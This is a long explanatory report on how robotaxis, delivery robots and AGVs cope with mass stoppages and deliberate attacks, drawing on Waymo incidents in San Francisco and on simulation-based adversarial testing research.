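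*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving AVs between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Staff probably missed many more because they were busy with the emergency. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already on the streets.

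The overload also affected emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. KQED reports that, from July 2026, a state law required companies to connect such callers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an AV safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as problems began. The timeline supports this view, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the ambulance set out in that time.

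Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about broken signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This deals with the cause directly, but one false instruction could make every car in an area less cautious where the lights still work. Waymo has to protect that instruction as carefully as a software update.

### The stoppage of 4 July 2026

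The next mass stoppage in San Francisco had different causes. On 4 July 2026, large crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Waymo had time to prepare, and it sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and agreed to restrict where riders could order cars, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). It also had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars. Even so, reports of stalled cars began arriving more than two hours before the show.

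More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the event, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Several ran out of battery power, so remote assistants could no longer help them move, and the traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them.

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people in the area lost phone service. Koopman explained that a car without a connection cannot get help from a remote assistant, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once even if all the cars are connected. Hiring more assistants would solve only the second problem. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". It has not said how many cars lost their connection or how long the others waited for an answer, so it is unclear how much either problem contributed.

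Stuck robotaxis can also trap one another. The president of the local firefighters' union told KQED that when the first car in a line cannot determine how to proceed, those behind it stop too. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the December power cut. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time and nobody can see the whole street.

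### Could someone cause a mass stoppage on purpose?

Neither event required anyone to break into Waymo's systems. In December the cars all reacted to dark traffic signals in the same way, and in July many of them were in the same crowded place. An adversary who made many cars uncertain at once could overload remote assistance without tampering with its software. That would probably be much harder than stopping one car with a cone, since in December it took a power cut across nearly a third of a city. But an adversary could also wait for such an event and add to the disruption when the operator has few staff to spare.

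The consequences may grow with the fleet. Waymo's assistants serve cars across the country, so a surge in requests from one city could also delay answers in others. Entrepreneur put the fleet at nearly 4,000 cars by the summer of 2026, up from 3,000 earlier that year. KQED reports that Waymo said at a hearing in March that it could bring in more assistants when demand rose, but did not say how many it had added. The SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with the city.

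People have already used the booking system to gather robotaxis in one place. In 2025, as a prank, about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo cars to the same street at the same time and did not get in. According to the organiser, the cars left after about ten minutes, each customer paid a $5 no-show fee, and Waymo stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning. Fees totalling about $250 would not deter a determined group. Limiting how many cars the dispatch system sends to one street would be more effective, and Waymo would not need to tell a prank from a crowd leaving a concert.

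## What should a vehicle or robot do while it is being attacked?

The pranksters who filled a San Francisco street with robotaxis did not get into them, so the cars could safely wait. Waiting is harder to justify when a car has passengers and somebody is trying to break in.

### Attacks on occupied cars

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo car carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. SFist, a local news site, reports that for six minutes he punched the windows and screamed at the passengers for "giving money to a robot". The car did not move because he was so close. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), he tried to open the locked doors and said he wanted to kill the passengers, so they were afraid to get out and run. They called the police and Waymo's support line, where staff said they would not manually direct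 the car away while someone was standing near it. A crowd gathered, and some people apparently cheered the man on. The car drove off when he stepped far enough away, and the police arrived later.

Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, reacted differently to an attack in Los Angeles. Five people on electric bikes surrounded the Waymo car he was riding in, banged on the windows and demanded that he open the doors. He refused. SFist reports that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the car's cameras were recording and a driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone.

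The attackers' aims may explain the difference. If the cyclists wanted to rob him, the locked doors stopped them. Fulop's attacker seemed angry at the car itself, and he could keep hitting it as long as it stood still.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* describes a longer attack on 9 May 2026. Two men stopped a Waymo car in San Francisco's Marina District, and it stayed where it was after one of them grabbed the bumper. They smashed its windows and climbed on it. The passenger, Sherman Watson, asked remote staff to move the car, but they declined. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

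None of these passengers reported a serious physical injury. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* found no reports of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed, though it described a man who tried a car's door handle, pulled out a knife and then walked away. This is some evidence for staying inside, but the good outcomes depended partly on luck. Fulop believed his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of alternating between windows.

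### Staying put and calling for help

If the car stays where it is, the police know where to find it. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* describes a woman whose robotaxi kept moving while a car full of men followed her nearly to her home. The emergency operator told her the police could not respond to a moving vehicle. She could have changed her destination in the app, perhaps to a police station, but she didn't know how.

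Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the company's plan for such events. Staff can sound the horn or play a warning through the car's outside speakers, including "Stop. Authorities are on their way." They typically answer passengers' calls within 60 seconds. Passengers may also see a screen prompt that lets them request urgent help or sound the horn themselves. Waymo submitted this plan more than three months before the attack on Watson, so by his account a feature in the plan was unavailable when he needed it.

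A warning may move a curious bystander, but it is less likely to stop someone who is already breaking windows in front of several cameras. The car also needs to leave promptly once it can. In a 2024 case that KQED reported, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded a passenger's phone number. The car stayed still after they moved away, and drove on only after she pressed the support button.

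### Creeping forward or reversing

Creeping forward can persuade someone to step aside, but it rarely gets a passenger away from an attacker. At the earlier limit of 1.6 m/s, which lets a car stop within a metre, an attacker can walk beside it and keep hitting the windows. To outrun most adults, the car has to reach about 20 km/h. If it accelerates at 2.5 m/s², that takes 2.2 seconds and just over 6 m of clear road. A car waiting close behind another at a red light doesn't have that room. Stopping further back would let it steer round the car in front.

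Reversing may be safer than trying to push past somebody standing in front of the car, because it moves the car away from them. But there may be traffic behind, as there was in the 2024 case. Moving in either direction could also make a person holding the bumper fall, or throw someone off the roof. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian when it moved without detecting where the person was.

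The car has the best chance to drive away when the attacker is beside it and the road ahead is clear. It could then accept a smaller gap at the side than in normal driving, provided that nobody is touching it or likely to fall under it. In January, such a rule might have let the car leave before the six minutes were up, but the published accounts don't show whether the attacker ever left enough room.

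All of this requires working sensors. The Star reports that in 2024 a man disabled an occupied robotaxi by covering its sensors. Under Waymo's plan, a car that detects such tampering stops, or stays stopped, until it is safe to continue. Software cannot reconstruct a covered camera's image reliably enough to justify driving through a crowd.

### Why an escape mode is difficult

An escape mode would go further by letting the car take a higher risk of hitting someone to save its passengers. SFist asks whether Fulop's car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. A human driver might do so and later plead self-defence, but a company would have to write the rule in advance for thousands of cars, without knowing who would be in front of them.

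Many people approach a stopped car for good reasons. Someone banging on the window may be running from an attacker, asking for a doctor, or warning that a child has fallen under the wheels. The car's cameras can record the banging but may not show the reason for it.

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that people come very close to stopped robotaxis 100,000 times, that 100 of these encounters are attacks, and that a detector flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless encounters. The table shows the results for the detector alone and for a car that also waits for the passenger to ask for urgent help, assuming that passengers ask in 80% of the flagged attacks and 1% of the false alarms.

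| What triggers the escape | Attacks | Harmless encounters | Share of triggers that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Detector and passenger's request | 76 | 10 | 88% |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much a passenger's judgement can add. Even with it, ten harmless encounters would still trigger an escape. A frightened passenger may mistake a beggar for a robber, and an impatient one may press the button to get through a protest.

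Even when a car correctly identifies its attacker, driving off can endanger other people. Onlookers had gathered round Fulop's car, and an escape could have injured one of them. If a car had an escape mode that accepted collisions, an adversary who knew about it could also trigger it to send the car towards other people. These risks rule out such a mode, and much the same risks rule out threatening pedestrians. A car can still leave sooner without being allowed to hit anyone if it gets better at judging when a route is clear.

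### Letting a remote worker decide

A remote operator can understand some scenes that software cannot, but may not be able to get the car away from an attacker. Waymo allows some of its staff to move a car remotely, but only slowly and over a very short distance, so an attacker could easily keep up with it.

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's handling of the power cut, told Gazetteer SF that an ordinary support worker would probably take longer to understand an attack than the passenger could safely wait. He suggested that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. Their employer would then have to accept responsibility for what they did, and he thought the industry was not ready for that.

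His objection about time is strongest for an attack with a weapon, which may be over in seconds, and weaker for the two long attacks in 2026. A specialist who took over after two minutes would still have had about four minutes left in the January attack and eight in the May one.

The specialist could not safely do all the driving, though. The connection has a delay, so the car's own emergency braking would have to stay on. The specialist would mainly tell the car which gap to use. Full remote driving would also be a more valuable target for intruders than an advice service, and it would fail wherever the mobile network did.

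Waymo's staff can also authorise police officers to switch a car to manual mode and drive it away. Staff have to be sure the officer is real, and the passenger has to wait for the officer to arrive.

### Unlocking the doors

Unlocking the doors lets passengers escape a fire, but it may also let an attacker in. The car should therefore keep its doors locked from the outside but always let passengers open them from the inside.

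Passengers who get out during an attack may be unable to get back in. Gazetteer SF describes men jumping on and off a stopped Waymo car in 2024. A bystander said that the women inside had got out and were then locked out, so they had lost their shelter and could not drive away. A car could reduce that risk by recognising its passengers' phones and letting them back in, but an attacker who had taken a phone could use it to get in too.

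### Avoiding trouble in advance

Waymo plans first to keep its cars away from trouble. It can route cars around an area, reduce their numbers near an event such as a parade, and receive alerts from some public safety agencies about places to avoid. If one car meets an unexpected road closure, staff can quickly reroute the others.

Avoidance works best when staff know where the trouble will be. During the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, Waymo withdrew from the city centre only after people had damaged its cars. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was working with the police to assess the situation. A faster withdrawal might have saved some cars, but it would not have helped Watson, whose attackers approached a single car at a traffic light on an almost empty road.

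The passenger in the 2024 phone-number case suggested that Waymo avoid the Tenderloin and parts of SoMa, two central San Francisco districts where she thought such incidents were more likely. Avoiding them permanently would take service away from everyone who lives there because of what a few people might do. The decision could also rest on poor evidence, since records of attacks are so incomplete. Briefly suspending service around a known event is easier to justify, as long as the company says when the suspension will end.

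### How a robot learned to avoid children

The best-tested way to avoid an attack comes from Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who sent a slow robot, Robovie II, through a shopping mall in Osaka. Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had attacked the same robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that when somebody blocked its way, Robovie II politely asked them to step aside. If they did not, it turned and went the other way.

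Turning back did not deter some of the children, who deliberately stepped into the robot's path again, particularly when they were in a group without adult supervision. Blocking often escalated to abuse, and in a couple of cases a child hit the robot's head with a bottle.

The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely. Its inputs were how long the robot had been interacting with people, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 m, a rough proxy for age. The estimated risk was higher when several children were near the robot without adults.

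The team combined this model with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so the robot could estimate the risk of abuse before the children surrounded it. When the risk was high, the robot changed course towards a taller person or a more crowded part of the mall, because an adult might step in and the children might behave better in front of one. The researchers tested the planner in the real mall, where it reduced abuse.

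A detour can save time even when nothing gets damaged. Suppose the direct route takes 20 seconds but has a 30% chance that children will delay the robot by three minutes. The expected time is 20 + 0.3 × 180 = 74 seconds. If a route past some adults takes 45 seconds and has a 5% chance of the same delay, its expected time is 45 + 0.05 × 180 = 54 seconds.

The method depends on helpful adults being nearby. A robot in an empty street has nobody to move towards, and one that treats tall people as protectors would head for an adult vandal. The height rule would also misclassify some short adults and wheelchair users as children, and they might find it strange or insulting when the robot veered away. Some children may enjoy chasing the robot.

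A robotaxi could not copy these movements, but it could also act before the attacker reaches it. Once someone has grabbed the bumper, the car has few options left. If the car recognised a person who was walking from vehicle to vehicle and hitting them, it could change lanes or take another street before reaching that person. A false alarm would then delay the trip by a few minutes, whereas a false alarm that triggered an escape mode could kill someone.

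### Robots that act distressed or angry

A robot that cannot leave may be able to change how people feel about hurting it. The evidence on whether children respond is mixed. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal test by the radio programme *Radiolab*, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a talking toy, upside down. They held the doll for a long time. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried about hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. In Osaka, however, half of the children interviewed thought that their abuse was "stressful or painful" for Robovie, but they had abused it anyway.

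Nishiwaki et al. (2024) designed several ways for a robot to express anger and compared them with a robot that showed none. They wanted to intervene early, because an initial obstruction can grow into persistent abuse. A robot can also withdraw its attention. Shelly, a tortoise-shaped robot, pulls its head and limbs into its shell for a while when a child hits it. In early tests, this reduced abuse and kept the children interested when the robot hid for a suitable length of time. A delivery robot that shut down whenever somebody hit it would be easy to stop, so this approach is better suited to toys.

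A vehicle or robot can also aim a display of distress at bystanders. Researchers have explored whether social pressure can persuade people to defend a robot that someone else is mistreating. That could help on a busy pavement, but bystanders may side with the attacker, as the crowd did in the January attack.

The ethical objection to a robot that acts hurt is that its pain is not real. In 2010 experts convened by British research councils argued that designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them about a robot's nature. Young children are one example of such users. If they learn that a crying machine feels nothing, they might also become slower to respond to a crying child or animal.

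Defenders of robots that feign distress can reply that the fiction is harmless, prevents damage and gives children practice in being kind. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, links the children's behaviour to research on animal abuse and suggests that people may learn empathy as they grow up. None of these studies followed children long enough to show whether such robots make them kinder or more callous.

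A robot can avoid much of the dispute over pretending to suffer by saying instead that it is blocked, that its cameras are recording or that a member of staff is coming. It should say these things only when they are true, because people who discover that nobody ever comes will stop believing the robot.

### Cameras, courts and new laws

A robotaxi records its attackers from several angles, but the recordings lead to a prosecution only if the police can identify the attacker, which they had not done in Denver. Cameras also deter only people who think about the consequences. Fulop said his attacker did not seem to be on drugs but was overcome with anger.

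Even a good recording may not help the passenger. Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack, and that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief", which treats it mainly as damage to the car. Waymo could make its cameras a stronger deterrent by promising to keep the video and give it to the police whenever a passenger reports a threat.

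The charges in San Francisco also focus on damage. In one of the 2025 incidents, the District Attorney alleged that a person stamped on the windscreen of an occupied Waymo car until it caved in, and all four charges were for vandalism. Vandalism is easier to prove than an intention to frighten a passenger. The Denver prosecutors' doubts about charging somebody for throwing eggs come from the same focus.

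A company can bring a civil suit for losses that involve no physical damage, such as cleaning costs and missed fares, without waiting for a prosecutor. It still has to identify the person responsible, who may be unable to pay. A successful claim by Waymo over a damaged windscreen would do little for a passenger.

Recent Californian legislation has focused on driverless-car companies. According to the California Highway Patrol, AB 1777 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car allegedly breaks a traffic rule, and sets further requirements from July 2026. A second bill, SB 1246, passed the legislature and went to the governor. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, says the bill would set state-wide standards for remote operation and give emergency crews more tools for dealing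 with disabled cars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analysed an earlier version that also covered manual override systems, with civil penalties for violations.

These measures could shorten an attack if they help police contact a company or move a car, but they do not penalize the person blocking the car. A manual override also has to be secure, because a control that lets a firefighter move the car could let an attacker steal it with the passenger inside.

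### Waymo's position and its critics

Waymo told KQED in 2024 that incidents like the phone-number case were "exceedingly rare", and pointed to its 100,000 rides a week. By January 2026 it was providing more than 450,000 a week. If one ride in a million involved an attack, that growth would take attacks from one every ten weeks to about one every two weeks. Attacks could therefore become routine for the support team while remaining rare for each passenger. Koopman predicted this problem of scale in 2024.

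Not all critics want the car to drive at people. Fulop complained that Waymo had no better policy than leaving passengers trapped, and he stopped using the service at night. Koopman compares a human driver to a ship's captain, who is responsible for whatever happens on board as well as for steering. Software that handles only the traffic does not take on that wider responsibility, and passengers cannot take it on themselves if they have no control over the car.

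California requires companies to plan for "hostile individuals". In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved Waymo's latest plan on 14 August, three months after the attack on Watson. They had to check whether the plan met the commission's requirements. They had asked for more detail on unaccompanied children and on passengers' safety during operational disruptions, but their decision gives no figures on how well Waymo protects passengers from attackers.

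Waymo could supply some of those figures because it keeps a categorised record of every contact with its support team. It could count the attacks on occupied cars and publish how long each passenger waited for support to answer, for the police to arrive and for the car to move.

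## How are vehicles tested against people who mean to interfere?

Attacks on driverless vehicles are too rare and too dangerous for engineers to learn from real ones alone. Engineers also want to know how a vehicle will react before anyone interferes with it, so they stage interference, mostly in simulators.

### Turning interference into a test

A test of deliberate interference starts with an actor who has a goal, such as a pedestrian who wants to make a car brake or a worker who wants to keep an automated guided vehicle from delivering its load. Engineers limit what the actor may do, for example how fast the pedestrian can move. They state a requirement for the vehicle precisely enough that a computer can check whether the vehicle meets it. They also need to measure coverage, which is how much of the range of possible situations they have tried.

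Many ordinary traffic tests don't simulate an intent to interfere. A simulated pedestrian may cross at a fixed moment whatever the car does, while one programmed to interfere can wait for the moment that causes the most trouble. The PlanFuzz search was also aimed at disruption, since it looked for scenes that would make a vehicle stop needlessly.

### The stepping-out test

Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb, steps into the path of a car and stays there. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 20.7 m to stop. The requirement is that it does not touch the pedestrian, and the engineers vary the distance s at which the pedestrian steps out. If the car has started braking but cannot stop in time, it hits the pedestrian at a speed of

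√(v² − 2a(s − v·t))

The table compares this car with one that had already slowed to 30 km/h, which needs only 9.1 m.

| Pedestrian steps out at | Car at 50 km/h | Car already slowed to 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops with 4.3 m to spare | Stops with 15.9 m to spare |
| 15 m | Hits at about 32 km/h | Stops with 5.9 m to spare |
| 10 m | Hits at about 44 km/h | Stops with 0.9 m to spare |
| 5 m | Hits at 50 km/h | Hits at about 27 km/h |

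If the car hits a pedestrian who appears 25 m ahead, it has failed, perhaps because it detected the person late. At 15 m, no car with the same speed, delay and brakes could have stopped, so a collision is not evidence of a fault in how the car reacted, unless it had room to steer around the pedestrian.

That excuse applies only after the pedestrian stepped out. If the car could see somebody waiting at the kerb, it could have slowed beforehand, and at 30 km/h it would have stopped in time at both 15 m and 10 m. The pass criterion therefore also has to cover how the car drives before the pedestrian steps out. For example, it could require the car to pass a visible person at the kerb no faster than 32 km/h, the highest speed from which it can stop within 10 m.

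Slowing from 50 km/h to 30 km/h as a precaution increases the time the car takes to cover 30 m from 2.2 to 3.6 seconds, and on a busy shopping street the car might never speed up again. People could also slow it deliberately by standing at the kerb. The test therefore needs a second requirement that limits how long the car may take to get past someone who never steps out, because a car that never moved would otherwise pass.

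### Deciding which collisions count

A simulated adversary with no restrictions can always cause a crash, because it can appear a metre in front of a moving car. Researchers therefore limit adversaries to plausible behaviour. *KG-ASG* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, requires the scenarios to make sense as traffic, be physically possible and be consistent with traffic rules. The last condition suits deliberate interference poorly, since many people who interfere break the rules. Physical limits, such as how fast a person can run or a car can brake, rule out impossible attacks but still allow illegal ones.

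Even a plausible adversary can cause collisions that no vehicle could avoid. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used two language models to write tests for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One model wrote scenarios in which other vehicles crowded the car being tested, and the other gave that model new guidance when the search stopped making progress. On average, 90.79% of the tests ended in a collision, but only 60.04% of those collisions counted as avoidable. That share was 39.80% in one set-up and 80.27% in another with a different policy for the car's speed.

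Ghazal and colleagues called a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 m of room to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. They left the reaction delay out of the stopping distance. Applied literally to the stepping-out test, the rule would count even the 15 m collision as avoidable, because the car hits the pedestrian 1.2 seconds after they step out and the road is still clear two seconds before impact. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds themselves and that the result is weak evidence of a correctable fault.

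A better method is to replay the encounter with a different driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, kept the hostile vehicle's movements the same but replaced the automated driver with a model of a careful and competent one. They blamed the automated car only if it crashed and the model driver did not. By this standard, the car was to blame for 88.7% of the collisions their method generated in city traffic, compared with 7.3 to 44.8% for three earlier methods.

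The share of collisions judged avoidable depends on the model driver. Two alternatives gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and the three model drivers disagreed on about 24% of the collisions. The main model driver could only brake along the car's original path, which partly explains why the share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues tested only encounters between vehicles and say that pedestrians and cyclists would need different rules. In the replay, the hostile driver also does the same thing whatever the other car does. A real adversary might see the car brake and cut in again, so some of the collisions counted as avoidable might not be.

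### A worker who keeps blocking an AGV

In a matching warehouse test, a worker tries to stop an AGV from making a delivery. The worker may walk at up to 1.5 m/s and enter the AGV's protective field as often as they like, but may not touch the vehicle or step closer than its stopping distance of 1.6 m. The distance limit allows a well-functioning AGV to avoid a collision, so the test mainly measures delay.

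Suppose the AGV travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s², and restarts after the field has been clear for two seconds. If the worker leaves the field just as the AGV stops, each interruption delays it by 3.5 seconds, of which two are spent waiting and 1.5 are lost to slowing down and speeding up. Ten interruptions would lengthen a trip along a 60 m aisle from 40 to 75 seconds. A worker who keeps returning before the two seconds are up can hold the AGV there indefinitely.

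No AGV can deliver its load if the worker keeps blocking the only aisle, so the test should not require it to. A fair set of requirements might be:

- The AGV never touches the worker.
- After three interruptions within two minutes, it alerts a supervisor.
- If another aisle is open, it tries that route.

The worker can walk as fast as the AGV drives and may follow it into the other aisle, so alerting a supervisor is the most important response to deliberate blocking. The engineers can then vary where the worker intervenes, whether another route exists and how many AGVs are queuing behind the blocked one. They should also include workers who cross the aisle several times for good reasons, to find out how often the AGV calls a supervisor unnecessarily.

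Existing simulators could support part of the blocking test. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026) describes WareRover, a warehouse simulator in which an experimenter can make an automated guided vehicle (AGV) break down at random or on demand. The simulator then marks off a protected corridor for maintenance staff and treats the AGV as unavailable. A broken AGV is a useful stand-in for a fixed obstacle, but the test also needs a simulated person who watches the AGV being tested and moves.

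### Covering the possible situations

Proma and colleagues measure coverage with a grid. They describe an AGV's situation by whether it is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a person is present and whether another AGV is present. These four yes-or-no factors give 2⁴ = 16 situations. Each added factor doubles the number, so ten would give 1,024.

The next stage is to run the AGV in these situations and record how often one situation turns into another and how often the AGV fails, for example by hitting something. In the case study, at each step, an AGV with nothing around it had an 85% chance of staying in that situation, a 6% chance of reaching a door, 5% of meeting another AGV, 3% of meeting a person and 1% of failing. Such probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chances at each step depend only on the current situation.

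A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching a failure from each starting situation. An AGV that started with nothing around it had a 20% chance of reaching a failure in fewer than ten steps. The chance was highest (44%) when only another AGV was present. Surprisingly, it was lowest (11%) when an obstacle, a person and another AGV were all present. These numbers are better read as an illustration of the method, because this was a preliminary case study and a 1% chance of failure at every step would be unacceptable in a real warehouse.

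The grid shows which situations testing missed, but the researchers left those situations out of the model. They assumed that four of the 16, all combining a door with a fixed obstacle, had not come up during testing, and they analyzed the other 12. Obstacles may rarely end up in doorways by accident, but someone could easily put one there on purpose. Engineers preparing for adversaries should set up the missing situations themselves instead of waiting for them to occur.

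The Markov chain also assumes that people come and go at random, but a hostile person could follow the AGV. With a person present and nothing else nearby, the AGV had a 7% chance of failing at each step. If that person stayed for nine steps and nothing else changed, the total chance of failure would be 1 − 0.93⁹ = 48%. The published model gives 37% for the same starting situation because the person often leaves. To represent an adversary, the model would have to let the person choose what happens next, and the model checker would search for the choices most likely to cause a failure.

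### Simulated pedestrians with a goal

Random tests are often wasted because the simulated pedestrians wander without getting in the car's way. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) gave the pedestrians a goal instead. Each was a software agent that could perceive the car's position and decide when to cross.

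The car drove along a straight road at 9 m/s (32 km/h). A test counted as useful if a pedestrian entered the road between 12 and 21 m ahead of the car. The researchers excluded anyone who stepped out closer than 12 m, which they treated as the distance the car needed to stop. They ran each behaviour 1,000 times from the same set of starting positions. The results below are for three pedestrians.

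| Behaviour of the pedestrians | Useful tests | Average computing time for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 0.09 s |
| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s |
| Cross when the car comes within range | 85.5% | 0.37 s |
| Choose the nearest pedestrian within range, who crosses alone | 71.7% | 0.49 s |

A simple goal doubled the share of useful tests. The advantage shrank when the researchers added more pedestrians, up to 20, because a crowded road produces encounters without planning. Sending everyone near the car into the road at once is less realistic than sending one person, though it might suit a test of an organised group.

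Chance and colleagues measured only how well the pedestrians created a test. The simulated car never braked or turned, so it could not pass or fail. The researchers also excluded pedestrians who stepped out within 12 m, which left out the cases that would show whether a car had slowed down early enough. The same agents could produce those cases if the excluded zone depended on the speed a careful car would have chosen, instead of the car's actual speed.

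### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing goes further by learning from each run how to make the vehicle fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the task as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here each s is a state of the simulated world, each a is a disturbance that the search program chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The program looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in E, because a likely failure is more urgent to fix than an unlikely one.

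In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 40 km/h. At each step, the program chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much error to add to the car's measurements of them. The simulator moved everyone accordingly and reported whether there had been a collision. The program received a small penalty for each unlikely choice and a very large one if the run ended without a collision. Over many runs, it learned to cause collisions with behaviour as ordinary as possible.

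The researchers compared two ways of searching for collisions in three scenarios. A neural network needed 800,000 to 1 million simulator steps per scenario. A search that built a tree of possible choices needed between 1.85 million and 1.61 billion, including enough repeats to make its results reliable. The tree search therefore took about 2 to 1,600 times as many steps, and the neural network also found collisions that were more likely to happen.

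In two of the scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had turned towards the car. In the third, they blamed the car because it ignored people until they were in the road and so had little time to react. They suggested that it also look for people beyond the kerb. The search had thus found that the car lacked the early caution needed in the stepping-out test.

Without a rule about blame, the search can keep finding the same unhelpful result. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the search with two cars and two pedestrians to find 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. When the researchers rewarded the program for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, 15 failures were of that type. In four others, a car came too close to a pedestrian,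 and in the other six, one car followed another too closely.

Most of the collisions found by the original search were not the car's fault. In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of rules on safe distances and proper braking. In every collision this search found, the car had behaved improperly, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, errors in the sensor data kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

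Tests of interference should keep some cases in which a pedestrian approaches a stopped car, because people do this to robotaxis on purpose. Although the car is not to blame for the contact, it is responsible for what it does next. The test can instead require the car, for example, to stay still while someone is touching the bumper and leave promptly once the way is clear.

The search also needs a different measure of likelihood for adversaries. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average keep walking in the same direction, and acknowledged that a more realistic model was needed. Under that assumption, repeatedly stepping in front of a car is very improbable, so the search would penalise it and avoid it where possible. The penalty for an adversary's action could instead depend on how much effort, skill or personal risk it requires.

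### Hostile drivers

A driver who wants to cause a crash usually also wants to avoid being in it. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) built a test around an attacker with both goals. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attacker led a column of four cars on a road where nobody could change lanes. The three cars behind used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead.

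The researchers wrote the attacker's goal in metric temporal logic, a language for precise statements about what happens over time. If φ₀ means that the gap behind the attacker is safe, and φ₁ and φ₂ mean the same for the next two gaps, the goal is

F(¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂) ∧ G φ₀

F means "at some point", and G means "always". The attacker succeeds if a gap between the other cars becomes unsafe at some point and the gap behind the attacker is always safe.

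The search program chooses a pattern of braking and acceleration, simulates it and calculates a score, called robustness, that shows how close the attacker came to the goal. For example, if a gap below 2 m counts as unsafe, a run in which the smallest gap between the other cars is 2.5 m comes closer than one in which it is 5 m, and is a better guide to what to try next. The program uses the scores to choose another pattern and repeats this up to 100 times for each combination of settings.

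The researchers found 169 to 246 successful attacks, depending on the pattern and the search method, when the attacker had to follow one of two fixed patterns, and 369 to 1,840 when the attacker could choose freely. The second experiment also covered more speeds and a different range of gaps, so only part of the increase can be due to the attacker's greater freedom. In the successful fixed-pattern attacks, the cars that collided differed in speed by 6 to 9 km/h on average and by at most 25 km/h.

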